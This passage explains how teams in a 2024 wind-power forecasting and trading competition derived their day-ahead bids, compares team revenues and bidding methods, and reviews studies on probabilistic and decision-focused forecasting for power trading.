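The 2024 competition used Britain's single imbalance price, with an adjustment for each team's own effect on it. Every megawatt-hour of surplus lowered the team's imbalance price by £0.07, and every megawatt-hour of shortfall raised it by £0.07. Revenue for each half hour was

*pq* + (*y* − *q*)[*b* − 0.07(*y* − *q*)].

The adjustment makes revenue quadratic in the bid. Its derivative with respect to *q* is *p* − *b* + 0.14(*y* − *q*), and setting the expected value of this to zero gives the best bid:

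*q* = E[*y*] + (E[*p*] − E[*b*])/0.14.

A team should therefore sell its expected output plus about 7.1 MWh for every £1 by which it expects the day-ahead price to exceed the imbalance price. If the expected output is 500 MWh and the expected difference is £10, the best bid is 571 MWh. The extra 71 MWh raises expected revenue by £357.

The formula uses only the mean of the output distribution. A wider distribution lowers expected revenue by £0.07 times the variance, but no bid can avoid that loss. The fourth-placed forecasting team, GEB, therefore trained a separate model on squared error for its bids. Pu and colleagues report that bidding this forecast instead of the median raised revenue by 0.10% in a 2023 test and 0.01% in the competition period.

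The table shows five teams' results over the three months. "Median" means that a team mostly sold its median forecast.

| Team | Average pinball loss | Revenue | Bidding method |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVK | 22.18 MWh | £88.88m | Model trained on past best bids |
| Rnt | 24.64 MWh | £88.29m | Median |
| GEB | 25.16 MWh | £88.18m | Median, later adjusted for expected prices |
| UI BUD | 23.18 MWh | £88.07m | Median, later adjusted |
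| Ihubex | 29.22 MWh | £87.64m | Price forecasts and rules to limit risk |

Among teams with pinball losses below 31 MWh, excluding one outlier, Browell and colleagues found that each extra 1 MWh of loss was associated with about £0.18m less revenue (95% confidence interval £0.11m to £0.25m). Better forecasters may also have been better traders, but the size of the effect is plausible. In a later test, GEB's final system had a pinball loss of about 24 MWh, and selling its median forecasts would have earned £4.4m less than selling the exact output, which is also about £0.18m per MWh of loss.

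Strategic bidding, which means deliberately selling more or less than the forecast output, added more than £500,000 each for SVK, Ihubex and GEB. No other team gained more than about £150,000 from it. Browell and colleagues equate £500,000 with a forecast improvement of over 10%. Ihubex ranked 12th in forecasting but seventh in trading.

SVK calculated the best bid for each past half hour and trained boosted trees to predict it from output forecasts, the calendar and average prices, which avoids separate price forecasts. Apart from the limits on bid size, the best bid is linear in output and prices, so the average of past best bids in similar conditions estimates the right bid directly. GEB estimated the expected price difference from the average difference at the same time of day over the previous two months. In Pu and colleagues' tests, bidding with this simple average earned more than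 bidding with several standard time-series models.

Rnt came second while mostly selling its median forecast. Browell and colleagues point to its unusual AI weather models as an explanation. When most British wind farms produce less than forecast, the system tends to be short of power and the imbalance price rises. A producer that falls short at the same time as most others then buys its shortfall at a high price, while an equally large shortfall at another time costs less, even though the pinball loss is the same for both.

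Selling the exact output in every half hour would have earned £92.0m, about £3.1m more than SVK made. Perfect decisions, which also require knowing both prices in advance, would have earned £105.2m. Most of the extra £13.2m is unattainable because imbalance prices depend largely on other participants' forecast errors.

### An advanced model against a simple one

*Quantifying the value of probabilistic forecasts when trading renewable hybrid power parks* (Lindberg, Zhu and Widén, 2024) uses almost two years of data from a Swedish park with wind turbines, solar panels and a battery. The advanced probabilistic model did not significantly improve on a simple probabilistic benchmark. Trading on the simple benchmark still earned more per unit of energy than trading on the point forecasts tested, even though the benchmark's forecasts were less accurate.

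A larger grid connection made probabilistic forecasts more valuable, but a point forecast was better when the battery could store 0.6 MWh per megawatt of installed wind and solar capacity. The forecast distribution may have mattered less in that case because a battery can absorb some forecast errors. Using a probabilistic model also cut the energy passing through the battery by 61 to 87%, which could reduce wear.

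### Training forecasts on the cost of decisions

*Structured Differentiable Optimization for Efficient Decision-focused Learning in Power Systems* (2026) notes that more accurate forecasts don't necessarily lead to better operating decisions, partly because training on squared error can fail to account for the different costs of forecasting too high and too low. Decision-focused learning instead trains a forecasting model on the cost of the decisions made using its forecasts.

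Under two-price settlement with fixed, known costs, quantile regression already does this, because the pinball loss at the right level is proportional to the imbalance cost. Other market rules need a different loss. For the 2024 competition, Pu and colleagues derived the revenue lost through forecast errors, which simplifies to

0.07 × (output error + 7.14 × price difference error)²,

where each error is the forecast minus the actual value, and the price difference is the day-ahead price minus the imbalance price. The two errors can cancel. If the output forecast is 71 MWh too high and the forecast price difference is £10 too low, the bid is almost exactly right.

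Pu and colleagues trained a small neural network on this loss after the competition. Over the competition period, it would have earned £88.12m, compared with £87.76m for a benchmark with the same inputs, trained to predict the price difference by minimising squared error. The network's gain over GEB's final strategy, which used simple price averages, was only 0.14% in that period and 0.16% in the 2023 test. Both gains are small enough that another few months of prices could reverse them.

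*Forecast Projection and Decision Regret* (2026), a study of battery trading, found no such gain. An equal-weight average of three statistical price forecasts beat every decision-trained model on held-out data from the Indian day-ahead market. One problem was that the decision loss barely determined the overall level of the price forecasts. A battery earns money from price differences between hours, so raising every forecast price by the same amount hardly changes when it should charge or discharge. Adding a squared-error term to the loss kept the forecasts closer to actual prices.
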